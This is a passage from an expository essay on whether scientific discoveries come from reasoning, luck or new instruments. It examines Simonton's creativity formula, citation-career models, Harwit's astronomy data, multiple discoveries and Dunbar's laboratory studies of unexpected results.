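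He then defines an idea's creativity, *c*, and its sightedness, *s*, which is the degree to which the person tries it because they already know its worth:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

s = p × u × v

Simonton gives the example of an idea that was unlikely to come to mind (*p* = 0.1), turned out to be very useful (*u* = 0.9), and began as an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5). Its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, and its sightedness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. The table compares this idea with other cases.

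| Case | p | u | v | Creativity (c) | Sightedness (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use of a formula known to work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lucky first guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obvious idea that unexpectedly fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful idea, half expected in both senses | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Simonton's example | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| Ideal serendipitous discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

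Highly creative ideas must have low sightedness because raising *p* or *v* lowers *c* and, for any useful idea, tends to raise *s*. A little algebra gives the exact limit. For any values of *p*, *u* and *v*,

√c + √s ≤ 1

An idea with a creativity of 0.64 can therefore have a sightedness of at most 0.04, since (1 − √0.64)² = 0.04. If the creativity is 0.81, the limit is 0.01. Creativity and sightedness can both reach 0.25, as in the fourth row, but they can't both be higher than that.

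An idea can have a low sightedness score even when the person wasn't guessing blindly. In Simonton's example, the person had a fair hunch, and *s* is tiny mostly because the idea was unlikely to come to mind. Simonton now prefers to measure blindness by 1 − *v* alone, which gives 0.5 for this idea. This measure seems closer to what Campbell meant.

### A finding or a definition?

Simonton generated 10,000 random combinations of the three numbers and plotted creativity against sightedness. The most creative combinations had very low sightedness, but his definitions guarantee this result algebraically, so it is not evidence about how scientists work. Simonton accepts that the need for blind variation follows directly from his definition of creativity, and that this can make the theory look like a tautology. In his chapter, Cziko raises the same worry about Campbell's original version.

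The definition isn't arbitrary, since the US Patent Office also requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious. But by this formula, the better the reasoning behind an idea, the less creative the idea is. Urbain Le Verrier, for example, had good reason to expect that an astronomer would find Neptune where he had calculated it should be. If his *v* for that prediction was 0.8, then *c* can't be more than 0.2, however original the prediction was. Simonton says that only an extremely valuable serendipitous discovery could get the full score. The formula therefore can't be used to find out how much of science depends on foresight, because it scores foresight lower by definition.

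To find out, researchers would have to estimate *v* for a fair sample of discoveries. Simonton estimates it for one step in the discovery of DNA's structure, when James Watson used models to see how the molecule's four bases fit together. Watson knew that one of four possible arrangements had to be right, which makes *v* about 0.25 for each. Simonton adds that Watson did not use Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions of the bases in DNA and would have made his search much more sighted. How blind a search is therefore depends on what the searcher uses as well as on what other people already know.

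Simonton offers predictions that could fail. If people mostly can't judge the worth of their ideas in advance, they should produce many useless ones before a good one, they should sometimes return to an idea they had set aside, and the quality of successive ideas should rise and fall unpredictably. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first attempt, he says, the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity. He wants this tested on a large, representative sample of well-documented discoveries, because anyone can pick single cases that fit.

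Even that test wouldn't distinguish Campbell's theory from Simon's very well. Simon also expected many false starts, particularly when a problem is new, and Simonton counts heuristic search and means-ends analysis among the processes that produce blind variations. Both theories can therefore describe the same episode. For example, Hans Krebs chose sensible substances to add to his liver slices, but he didn't know that ornithine would be the one that mattered. The remaining dispute is about how many candidates a researcher must usually try, and how far knowledge reduces that number.

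### Are scientists' guesses guided?

Critics mostly think that knowledge greatly shortens the process of trial and error. The philosopher Kronfeldner points out that "blind" variation has at least three meanings. Variation is random if every idea is equally likely. It is undirected if the factors that make people keep an idea don't affect whether it occurs, which is how biologists think of genetic mutation. It is unjustified if people don't know in advance whether the idea is good.

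Kronfeldner's example is August Kekulé, the German chemist who worked out that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him both think of the ring and judge it. His guess was therefore directed, unlike a mutation, but it was still unjustified because it might have been wrong. Kronfeldner concludes that scientific ideas are blind only in the third sense, which means little more than that people make mistakes. She applies this even to Fleming, whose earlier training made him more likely to see a use for the mould.

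She is right that the weaker claim doesn't explain how anyone thinks of a good idea. But it isn't empty, because people's ignorance varies a lot from case to case. Haber could predict the effect of pressure much better than the effect of a new catalyst. How often scientists have good predictions to work from and how often they have poor ones is a factual question, even if calling the second case "blind" adds nothing to the answer.

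The psychologist Robert Sternberg also argued that creative people's ideas are guided, and in 1999 he compared belief in Simonton's version of the theory to "conventional religious faith". Robert Weisberg, another psychologist, stresses expertise and ordinary thinking. He and Simonton argued for years, sometimes heatedly, but Simonton reports that their positions have moved closer. Simonton's revised theory applies only to what people do when their expertise isn't enough. He also thinks expertise matters more in the physical sciences than in the social sciences or the arts, so even in his view the role of blind trial depends on the field.

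Liane Gabora, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, objects to the idea of selection as well. In biology, natural selection explains adaptation because mutations are close to random with respect to what the organism needs. Gabora (2011) argues in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* that if expertise already biases people towards good ideas, then that bias explains much of the improvement and selection explains less. She thinks creative minds work by "generating few possibilities intelligently". People also tend to have ideas one after another, and each idea changes how they judge the next, so the ideas don't compete as a set of rivals the way variants do in natural selection.

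Gabora's best-known dispute with Simonton is about the 45 dated sketches that Picasso made for his painting *Guernica*. Simonton had people put figures from the sketches in the order that best showed progress towards the finished work. Their order did not match the order in which Picasso had drawn them, and Simonton took this as a sign of blind trial. Gabora replies that Picasso may only have been moving between parts of the painting in some of the cases that look like backtracking, and that he may still have learned something from a sketch he abandoned. Both points also apply to laboratory notebooks, where a researcher may have learned what to do next from an experiment that looks like a dead end.

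Simonton once held a more specific theory, taken partly from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that the unconscious mind shuffles ideas during a break from work until a good combination comes up. Kronfeldner counters it with experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues (1995), who found that the length of a break did not by itself affect how often people had a sudden insight. Insight became much more likely when people had first reached an impasse and then came across a relevant clue during the break. The accidental clue helped because they already had a problem to apply it to, much as years of trying helped Goodyear see what the stove had done to his rubber.

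### Can scientists tell which work will succeed?

Nobody can observe most of the ideas that a scientist considers and drops, so Simonton studied finished works instead. His equal-odds rule holds that the share of a person's works that become hits doesn't depend on how many works they produce. If the rule is right, scientists can have more hits by producing more works. For example, if 2% of papers are hits, someone who writes 50 papers has about a 64% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and someone who writes 100 has about an 87% chance.

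Simonton now says that the rule can't be a direct test of Campbell's theory, because a published paper contains many ideas that have all already survived the author's selection. Several studies have challenged the rule itself. The rule is still relevant to the role of luck, since researchers who could foresee which projects would succeed might be expected to get better at choosing them.

The most thorough career study is by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. From the records of 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals, they concentrated on 2,887 with careers of at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper had received after ten years, and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek, for example, won a Nobel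 Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

This seems to conflict with the common observation that scientists do their best work fairly young. The physicists' top papers did mostly come in the first 20 years of their careers, but the timing came from how many papers they wrote at each stage. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers and left the publication dates alone, they got the same pattern. Citations also did not rise before the best paper or stay high after it.

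Sinatra and colleagues then tested whether luck and productivity could explain everything. In their first model, every paper by every physicist drew its citations from the same distribution, like tickets from one lottery. This model failed. Some physicists' papers did consistently better than others', and the top papers tended to come from people whose other papers also did well. The second model added a personal factor, *Q*:

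citations after ten years = Q × p

Here *p* is the potential of an individual project and is unrelated to Simonton's *p*. It varies at random in the same way for every scientist. *Q* is how much a given scientist raises or lowers that potential, and it stays the same for life. This model fitted much better. The team compared *Q* in the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, and in 95% of cases the difference was no larger than chance would produce.

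The personal factor, *Q*, makes a big difference to how many citations a physicist's best paper can expect. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 needs at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, whereas one with a *Q* of 10 and the same number of papers can expect one with 250. Doubling the number of papers adds seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

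Most of the variation is still between projects. The model multiplies *Q* by *p*, so their logarithms add, and the team's estimates of the variance are 0.93 for log *p* and 0.21 for log *Q*. About 82% of the variation between papers on this log scale therefore comes from *p*. This figure measures differences in citations, and *p* covers everything that varies from one of a scientist's papers to the next, including how good the question was and how hard they worked on it, so 82% is not the share of luck in discovery. It does show that knowing who wrote a paper is a poor guide to how often it will be cited.

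*Q* isn't necessarily talent. Sinatra and colleagues could not explain why *Q* differs between scientists, and they list education, institution, gender and field size among the possible causes. Their sample also leaves out people who quit science early, some of whom may simply have been unlucky.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, shows that something like *Q* could arise without any differences in talent. Simkin had earlier estimated from repeated misprints that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. One non-existent paper, a sample reference in a publisher's template, was cited 400 times. In his model, authors are more likely to copy references to scientists who already have many citations. He simulated 1,000 equally able scientists with 25 papers each and looked at the 25 most-cited papers. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist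 had three or more of them. If all papers had equal odds, the chance of this would be about 0.2%. Simkin also found an error in how Sinatra and colleagues had calculated one prediction of their luck-only model. Correcting it improves that model's fit, but the model with *Q* still fits better.

Simkin's model shows only what could have produced the pattern. He accepts that citations aren't wholly arbitrary. Of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a top award in mathematics, 27% were among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians, far more than expected by chance. But most of the winners were not in that group, including Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem.

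Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018) later reported, in *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, that a scientist's second and third biggest hits tend to come close in time to the biggest. Most scientists had one such streak, which lasted about four years, and they didn't publish more than usual during it. The streak could start at any point in a career, so the timing of the best paper still looks random, but the hits are not independent of one another. A good topic or a new method might raise a scientist's odds of another hit for a while.

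These studies suggest that experienced scientists are no better than beginners at picking the project that will make them well known, or that whatever they gain in judgement they lose in some other way. They don't show that scientists think without foresight. As Kronfeldner notes, careers combine so many influences that the results may look random however scientists come up with their ideas.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

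Researchers can observe the trials directly in experiments. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Two things affected its speed. It accelerated faster with the weights near the centre, and it got a better start if they were slightly unbalanced in the right direction.

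The participants worked in 14 chains of five. Each person had five tries and saw the last two designs of the person before them, along with the speeds of those designs. Everyone then took a test, predicting which of two wheels would be faster. The wheels got faster from the first person in a chain to the last, but the test scores did not improve. In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this didn't speed up progress. Most of the theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who received such a theory tended to explore the other factor less.

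The experiment supports the selection half of Campbell's theory. People can keep what works and build on it without knowing why it works, and an incomplete theory can narrow their search to the wrong place, as it did for Marina Dubova's simulated scientists. The experiment is weaker evidence for blindness, because the participants chose their changes for reasons, even if incomplete ones, and someone who fails a test of the whole mechanism may still have useful hunches about it.

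The result may also not hold up. Osiurak and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, partly repeated the experiment and found that people's understanding did improve along with the wheel. And the task suited trial and error unusually well. Each try took little time, the speed was easy to measure, there were only four weights to move, and someone else had already invented the wheel. Testing a drug in patients can take years and give unclear results, so medical researchers have much more reason to think before they try one.

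### When a goal gets in the way

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman go further than Campbell, who assumed that people select whatever brings them closer to solving their problem. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that this is often a mistake, because the steps that lead to an ambitious goal may not resemble it. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build computers, and anyone who judged the tubes by how well they computed would have thrown them away. Stanley and Lehman recommend looking for whatever is new and interesting, because it may later lead to something valuable. Campbell had made an early version of this point in his remark about roundabout solutions.

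*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports an experiment with simulated robots in mazes. A program made random changes to the robots' controllers and chose which robots to copy. One version favoured the robots that finished nearest to the exit. The other ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished somewhere few others had been. The harder maze had a dead end close to the exit, so a robot on the right route first had to move away from the exit. The version that aimed for the exit solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and the version that looked for novelty solved it in 39.

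The best objection is that the experimenters built a good deal of knowledge into their measure of novelty. They compared robots by where they finished, which is what matters in a maze, and the outer walls limited how many new places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering into empty space, and the search for novelty succeeded in only 5 of 40 runs. The search that aimed for the exit did no better, succeeding in 2. Chemistry is more like the open maze, because chemists can make endless new compounds that nobody has any use for. A chemist looking for interesting ones needs some idea of what makes a compound interesting, which takes the kind of knowledge that Simon thought guided a search.

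Stanley and Lehman don't object to modest goals, where people can already see the steps. But it is hard to tell which goals are modest. The Oxford team's plan to turn penicillin into a medicine was workable in 1939 because Fleming had already found the mould. Ten years before Fleming's discovery, a team with the same aim and skills would not have known to look at moulds, or would have had to test a great many of them.

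## The view that instruments and accumulated knowledge make discoveries possible

Some scholars think discoveries depend mostly on the instruments and knowledge available at the time, and much less on the discoverer's reasoning or luck. The Oxford team's work, for example, depended on Fleming's mould. Galileo found four moons of Jupiter in 1610 because he had a telescope that magnified 20 times. Aristotle could not have found them without a telescope, even with better reasoning or more luck.

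### Krauss's survey of famous discoveries

Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, defends this view in *Predictable serendipity* (2026). He examined over 750 major discoveries, including all those that had won scientific Nobel Prizes by 2022, and found that about one in six had a reported moment of serendipity. Krauss argues that these serendipitous discoveries usually came soon after someone first used a powerful new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them too. His examples include the discovery of cells with an improved microscope, X-rays with a discharge tube, and a planet outside the solar system with a new spectrograph, an instrument that splits starlight into its colours.

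The planet 51 Pegasi b is an imperfect example of accidental discovery, because Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz were already searching for small companions of stars when they found it in 1995. They were surprised that such a large planet orbited its star in about four days.

Krauss (2024) built the list in *Redefining the scientific method* by combining all 533 Nobel-winning discoveries from 1901 to 2022 with 228 others from seven books that list the 100 greatest scientists and their discoveries. Working mainly from the publication that announced each of the 761 discoveries, he recorded whether the researchers had collected observations, run an experiment, tested a proposed explanation, and used a complex method or instrument. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) also recorded whether each Nobel discovery relied on a new tool, meaning a recently developed one that the discoverers were the first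 to apply to their problem.

By this coding, 94% of the 761 discoveries involved observation, 81% involved testing a hypothesis and 75% involved an experiment. Most famous discoveries therefore involved testing an idea, though not necessarily the one that made the work famous.

Published papers are a better source for the methods behind a discovery than for the accidents, which scientists often leave out. Later storytellers may also add accidents that never happened. Dattani (2026) doubts the familiar story that Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays when he noticed a screen glowing in a dark room (*The trouble with serendipity*). Röntgen had his notes burned after his death, so nobody can check the story. Krauss's figure of one in six is the share of discoveries with a reported accident, so the true share could be higher or lower.

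### Do new tools cause discoveries?

Krauss's list contains only successes, so it can't show how much a new tool improves a researcher's chances. Suppose that 10,000 projects produce 100 famous discoveries, and that 80 of these used a new tool. If only 1,000 of the projects had a new tool, 8% of them succeeded, compared with about 0.2% of the rest. If 8,000 had one, the success rate was 1% with or without it. The list of 100 discoveries would be the same in both cases. Most purchases of a new instrument lead to no famous discovery, and a fair test would have to count those too.

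Another problem with using tools to explain luck is that, according to Krauss, new methods help to predict discoveries whether or not people call them serendipitous. If so, new tools may explain why discoveries happen when they do, but not why some are surprising and others go as planned.

Some of his broader claims are also true partly by definition. He finds that every Nobel-winning discovery used a sophisticated method or instrument, but he counts mathematics and statistics among these, and it would be hard to do modern science without any of them. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces more than 350 fields to new methods or tools. In about a quarter of these cases the field is the tool, as with laser physics, so the tool had to come first.

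The other difficulty is that people usually build tools on purpose. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss looks at ten methods and instruments that led to many later Nobel-winning discoveries and finds that their inventors were generally trying to overcome a limit of an existing tool. Theodor Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which separates tiny particles by spinning them very fast, because the microscopes he used to study them weren't good enough. Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, because the ultracentrifuge didn't separate proteins well. Ernst Ruska built an electron microscope to see things too small for visible light to reveal. An exception is Charles Townes, who had no particular use in mind for the maser, the forerunner of the laser.

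These were mostly directed searches, and fairly cheap ones. Ernest Lawrence's first working model of his particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or $467 in 2025 prices. Any surprising discovery a biologist later made with Ruska's microscope depended on Ruska's deliberate work. Deliberate work can also depend on luck. Max von Laue's 1912 method of using X-rays to study crystals was possible only because Röntgen had come across X-rays in 1895. Reasoning and luck therefore remain important despite Krauss's evidence, because both helped to produce the tools.

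Tools may also speed up research without revealing anything surprising. In *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, Spescha (2026) argues that fields advance fastest when researchers can test physical objects quickly, cheaply and many at a time. A machine's failure is also easier to interpret than a doubtful result in economic data, because engineers can usually find the faulty part. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel fits this account well. A good instrument can help with both Simon's kind of search and Campbell's by making each trial cheaper.

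### Harwit's 43 cosmic phenomena

The best evidence that tools matter comes from astronomy, where researchers can't experiment on most of the things they study and depend heavily on new ways of observing them. In *Physicists and astronomy*, Harwit (1981) summarised his book *Cosmic Discovery*, for which he examined the histories of 43 main kinds of phenomenon in the universe. The list starts with stars and planets, known since antiquity, and goes up to 1974. Thirteen of the 43 were discovered in 1962 or later, when astronomers were gaining X-ray, gamma-ray and infrared detectors and much sharper radio telescopes.

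Harwit measured how old the necessary technology was when each discovery was made. By far the largest share of discoveries from 1954 to 1979 came within five years of the introduction of a powerful technique they required. None came from an instrument more than 25 years old. Discovery was sometimes quick in earlier centuries too. Galileo, for example, published his first results within 18 months of the first recorded description of a spyglass. Harwit concluded that a new instrument soon stops revealing new phenomena, although it remains useful for studying known ones.

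This timing is stronger evidence than a list of discoveries that used tools. If instruments were just standard equipment, we wouldn't expect discoveries to cluster soon after new ones were introduced. But Harwit also worked backwards from successes, so his figures don't give the chance that a new instrument will lead to a discovery. His count also favours instruments because he listed kinds of object and event that people can observe and left out purely theoretical discoveries such as black holes, which no one had yet convincingly observed.

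He found that theory seldom guided these observers. Theorists had proposed neutron stars about four decades before astronomers discovered pulsars, which are rapidly spinning neutron stars, but nobody found pulsars by following up the proposal. Astronomers found the first white dwarf a couple of decades before anyone could explain it correctly. Accumulated knowledge and instruments therefore don't always work together. In much of astronomy, people needed an instrument to find something and a theory to understand it, and they often got the two many years apart.

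Harwit thought discoveries still needed luck, even with instruments. Karl Jansky was studying noise on radio telephone links in 1931 when he found radio waves coming from the Milky Way. Victor Hess was studying atmospheric electricity when he discovered cosmic rays on a balloon flight in 1912. According to Harwit, none of the many observers he named had clearly anticipated what they would find.

They also needed to know their equipment well. In 1961 E. A. Ohm, an engineer at Bell Labs, found that a large horn-shaped antenna picked up slightly more noise than he could explain, equivalent to about two degrees. Another system gave a similar excess two years later. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, also at Bell Labs, did not become sure enough of their measurements to look for a cause outside the antenna until 1965. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton recognised the noise as radiation left over from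 the beginning of the universe. George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted such radiation more than a decade earlier, but neither group knew of the prediction. The antenna made the discovery possible, but several more years passed before anyone ruled out the ordinary explanations and met people who knew what the noise could be.

Harwit also found that outsiders made many of the discoveries. Physicists made two-thirds of the major observational discoveries after the Second World War, although they made up less than a third of the people working in astronomy. They often built their own instruments and had sole use of them, which made it easier to tell an instrument fault from a new phenomenon. He worried that visiting researchers at large shared observatories would not know the equipment well enough to do this.

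### What Hubble was for, and what it found

The Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990, allows a more direct comparison, because its planners wrote down its goals. In *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data*, Norris (2016) compared these goals with the telescope's ten greatest discoveries, as chosen by *National Geographic* in 2005.

| How people planned the work | Discoveries in the top ten | Number |
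|---|---|---|
| As a key project in the funding proposal | A better value for the expansion rate of the universe | 1 |
| As a project by individual scientists, but not a key project | Images of galaxies around quasars; masses of very large black holes; atmospheres of planets around other stars; planetary nebulae | 4 |
| Not in advance | Dark energy; a comet's collision with Jupiter; the "deep field" images of distant galaxies; discs around young stars in Orion; galaxies that produce gamma-ray bursts | 5 |

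The unplanned half includes two of the three most-cited discoveries and dark energy, the only one to win a Nobel Prize. Norris concludes that a new telescope's goals poorly predict what it will discover, and that a telescope that only meets its goals is probably underperforming.

*From Cosmic Birth to Living Earths* (2015), a report on the future of space telescopes, notes, however, that Hubble's three key projects all succeeded. Only one produced a discovery on the magazine's list. The planners predicted well what astronomers could measure, but not which results would seem most important in 2005.

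Whether a discovery counts as planned also depends on whose plan is considered. *From Cosmic Birth to Living Earths* gives the large black holes and the planetary atmospheres as examples of discoveries that none of Hubble's planners could have imagined, whereas Norris classes both as planned because individual scientists had intended the work. Norris later refers to the 90% of discoveries that are unexpected. His own table puts the unplanned share at half, so the 90% fits the Hubble figures only if the four projects by individual scientists also count as unexpected.

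Astronomers made some of these "unplanned" discoveries through deliberate work. In 1998 two teams were carefully measuring exploding stars to find out how much gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. Both expected it to be slowing, but found that it was speeding up. The deep fields came from deliberately pointing the telescope at apparently empty patches of sky for days to see what was there. The comet is different, since nobody could have planned for it before its discovery in 1993.

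Norris also cites a count by the astronomer Ron Ekers of 17 major astronomical discoveries over about 60 years. Seven came from observations designed to test a hypothesis or study a known type of object, and ten (59%) were unexpected, which is close to the Hubble figure. Both samples are small and include only discoveries that somebody had picked out as important. Astronomy is probably also an extreme case. By Krauss's coding, about half of its Nobel-winning discoveries did not combine observation, experiment and hypothesis testing, compared with a quarter in physics.

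More powerful instruments won't necessarily lead to more surprises. Jocelyn Bell discovered pulsars in 1967 when she was reading paper charts by eye and noticed some "scruff" that she knew wasn't interference. Norris works on a radio survey that was designed to detect about 70 million galaxies, when all previous radio astronomy had found about 2.5 million. Nobody can look through that much data. The telescope's software also reduces some 70 petabytes of data a year to about 4, and may discard signs of something new. Norris wants to use machine learning to search for oddities on purpose, because otherwise astronomers will mostly answer questions they had already thought to ask.

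### When several people make the same discovery

If tools and knowledge put a discovery within many people's reach, two or more of them should often make it independently, as the two teams did with dark energy. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such multiple discoveries, including calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, by Darwin and Wallace. Four people observed sunspots in about 1611, soon after the telescope became available. Ogburn and Thomas argued that the supply of talented people changes little from one generation to the next, while the stock of existing inventions keeps growing, and that the steamboat was inevitable once people had both boats and steam engines.

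Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have been multiples if other scientists hadn't stopped when they saw the published result. He accepted that some scientists were much better than others. Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and it took many other scientists to make the same discoveries. Merton concluded that a genius does the work of several people, but that science could eventually make the same discoveries without any particular genius.

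Simonton replied in 1979 that chance alone would produce multiples, even if no discovery were inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price had earlier offered a simple picture of how this works. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples will attract two or three hands, and others none. If the average number of discoverers per possible discovery is *m*, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly *k* people make it:

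P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

With an average of one, the formula gives the shares below. The last two columns compare its predictions with 264 multiples that Merton and Elinor Barber collected.

| Independent discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Expected among 264 multiples | Merton and Barber's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | – | – |
| 1 | 36.8% | – | – |
| 2 | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
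| 4 | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 4 | 17 |

About 37% of the possible discoveries are never made. Of the 63% that somebody makes, about 42% (26.4/63.2) are multiples. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with people missing more than a third of what they could have found.

The model fits Merton and Barber's numbers fairly well, except that it predicts too few discoveries with five or more discoverers. If discoveries were nearly inevitable, with 99% of possible ones made, the model would require an average of about 4.6 discoverers per possible discovery. The most common number of discoverers would then be four, and only about 11% of multiples would involve exactly two people, compared with 68% in Merton and Barber's collection.

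Merton has a good answer to this, which is that publication cuts short other attempts at the same discovery. The people in Price's orchard can't see that an apple has gone, but scientists read journals and usually drop a problem once someone has solved it. The low number of discoverers may therefore show only that scientists learn of each other's results quickly. The 37% also depends on how long people keep trying. If an average of one person makes a given discovery every ten years, the chance that nobody has made it is 37% after ten years but only about 2% after 40 (e⁻⁴). Under the same model, then, a discovery can be likely to come late but very likely to come eventually, as long as people stay interested in the problem.

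Researchers often do lose interest, or never have any, and this changes the numbers. Suppose half of all possible discoveries are on popular topics and have an average of 1.8 discoverers, while the other half have an average of 0.2. The overall average is still one, but now about 49% of the discoveries are never made, and about 55% of those made are multiples. Crowding into the same topics produces more multiples and also leaves more undiscovered, so even a very high rate of multiples would be weak evidence that discoveries in general are inevitable.

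Recent researchers have found better ways to identify multiples than collecting famous stories. Michaël Bikard looks for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together for the same finding. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Scooped!* (2025) uses a public database of protein structures. Scientists deposit a structure there before its public release, so the dates can show that a second team finished its work before it could see the first team's result. Most of the teams that came second still published, though they received about 20% fewer citations. This supports Merton's suspicion that there is often someone close behind. However, proteins are a favourable case for this view, since everyone can see which structures are missing and the methods are standard.

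It can also be hard to say whether two people discovered the same thing. Thomas Kuhn studied 12 people who had each grasped an important part of energy conservation between 1830 and 1850, and concluded that they had not all said the same thing. They look like 12 discoverers of one law mainly because later physicists combined their ideas. Describing a discovery broadly makes it seem more inevitable and less unique.

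### Who, when and whether

In this view, luck plays a smaller part, but it still affects who makes a discovery and when. Penzias and Wilson won a Nobel Prize for detecting radiation from the early universe, which they first noticed as unexplained noise in their antenna at Bell Labs. Luck mostly decided who got the credit, because a group at Princeton was already building a receiver to look for the radiation, and somebody else would probably have found it soon afterwards.

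In other cases the delay could have been much longer. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. Supporters of inevitability can cite this rediscovery, but biologists had gone 34 years without using the laws. A similar delay in discovering a medicine could lead to a great many deaths, so chance is important even if it affects only when discoveries are made.

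In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani doubts that all discoveries were bound to be made. He accepts that science is cumulative and that people often race to solve the same problem, but warns that hindsight makes chance events look inevitable. We know which route led to a discovery, but we can't rerun history to see how many other routes there were or how often people would have taken them.

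Pievani discusses Darwin and Wallace, the standard example of an idea that people at the time were ready to discover. Wallace reached the theory of natural selection about 15 years after Darwin, and both had read Thomas Malthus on population and studied the distribution of species on islands. Pievani asks what either would have discovered without the opportunities his travels gave him. This is a serious objection to treating multiple discoveries as independent tests of whether an idea was inevitable. If two people reach the same idea because they had the same unusual experiences, we learn that those experiences can lead to the idea, but not that it would have appeared without them.

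Pievani also suggests that the most important discoveries are more likely to be serendipitous, because little-known scientists are freer than famous ones to leave established ways of thinking. He calls this a clue rather than a proof, which seems right. Harwit's physicists were outsiders to astronomy, and half of Krauss's ten toolmakers were not yet professors. But they usually succeeded by bringing or building a better instrument, so their success is at least as good evidence that tools matter.

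The more persuasive argument for contingency is that the tools depend on choices that could have gone differently. *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog post about Krauss's study, asks whether we will blame bad luck for discoveries we miss because nobody paid for the right instrument. Gamma-ray bursts, number 42 on Harwit's list, became known in 1973 because the US military had launched satellites to watch for secret nuclear tests. Astronomers didn't have to persuade anyone to pay for those satellites, though they would probably have found the bursts eventually without them.

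## How often results surprise the researchers who obtain them

Most of the discoveries discussed so far are famous, and people described them after they knew the outcome. Such cases can't show how often ordinary research surprises the people doing it. To find that out, someone has to record what researchers expect before they know the results. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year doing this in biology laboratories.

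### A year in four laboratories

Dunbar explains in *How scientists think* that he approached six leading biologists at a major American university and chose four of their laboratories. He followed 19 research projects that had just started or were about to, so nobody knew which would succeed. In the largest laboratory, two of the four projects he followed led to discoveries, one of them during a meeting he was taping.

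He spent the first four months getting to know the researchers, reading their grant proposals and attending their meetings. Many of their new ideas came up in the weekly laboratory meeting, where one scientist presented recent results and the others questioned them, so he used recordings of these meetings as his main evidence. Before each meeting he asked the presenter what their hypotheses were, what they thought the data meant and what they planned to do next, and he interviewed them again afterwards. The recordings were more reliable than memory, since the scientists often couldn't recall the steps that had led them to an idea.

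Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker counted surprises in four meetings from the largest laboratory. Two coders independently classed each finding as "unexpected" if the scientist had predicted something else or expressed surprise, "expected" if it agreed with a prediction, and "exploratory" if the scientist had made no prediction and ran the experiment to see what would happen. The meetings covered six experiments with a total of 70 conditions. Of the 70 findings, 22 were expected, 18 were unexpected and 30 were exploratory.

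About 26% of the findings were unexpected, or 45% of the 40 for which the scientists had made a prediction. People usually quote a higher figure from Dunbar's work. *The Biology Of Physics*, a later summary by Dunbar, puts the share at over half of the findings in the four laboratories. According to a conference report in Times Higher Education, more than half of the experiments in his recordings produced unexpected results. Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* reproduces a magazine account that puts the figure at more than 50% of the data, and over 75% in some laboratories.

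Counting surprises by experiment can give a very different result from counting them by finding. The six experiments had about 12 conditions each. If each condition independently had a 26% chance of a surprise, about 97% of 12-condition experiments would contain at least one (1 − 0.74¹²). Surprises probably come in clusters, so the real figure would be lower, but "half of experiments" could still be a much weaker claim than "half of findings". If we also count the exploratory results with the unexpected ones, nobody had correctly predicted 69% of the findings.

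These were also leading laboratories working on hard problems, and Dunbar and Baker chose this one for the count because it had produced many expected and many unexpected findings. *Sources of scientific creativity* (2017), a smaller study in Dunbar's style, followed one laboratory at the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology for five months. Eight of the laboratory's 15 findings were unexpected, but with so few findings, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. Still, both studies suggest that good scientists are often wrong about what their next experiment will show.

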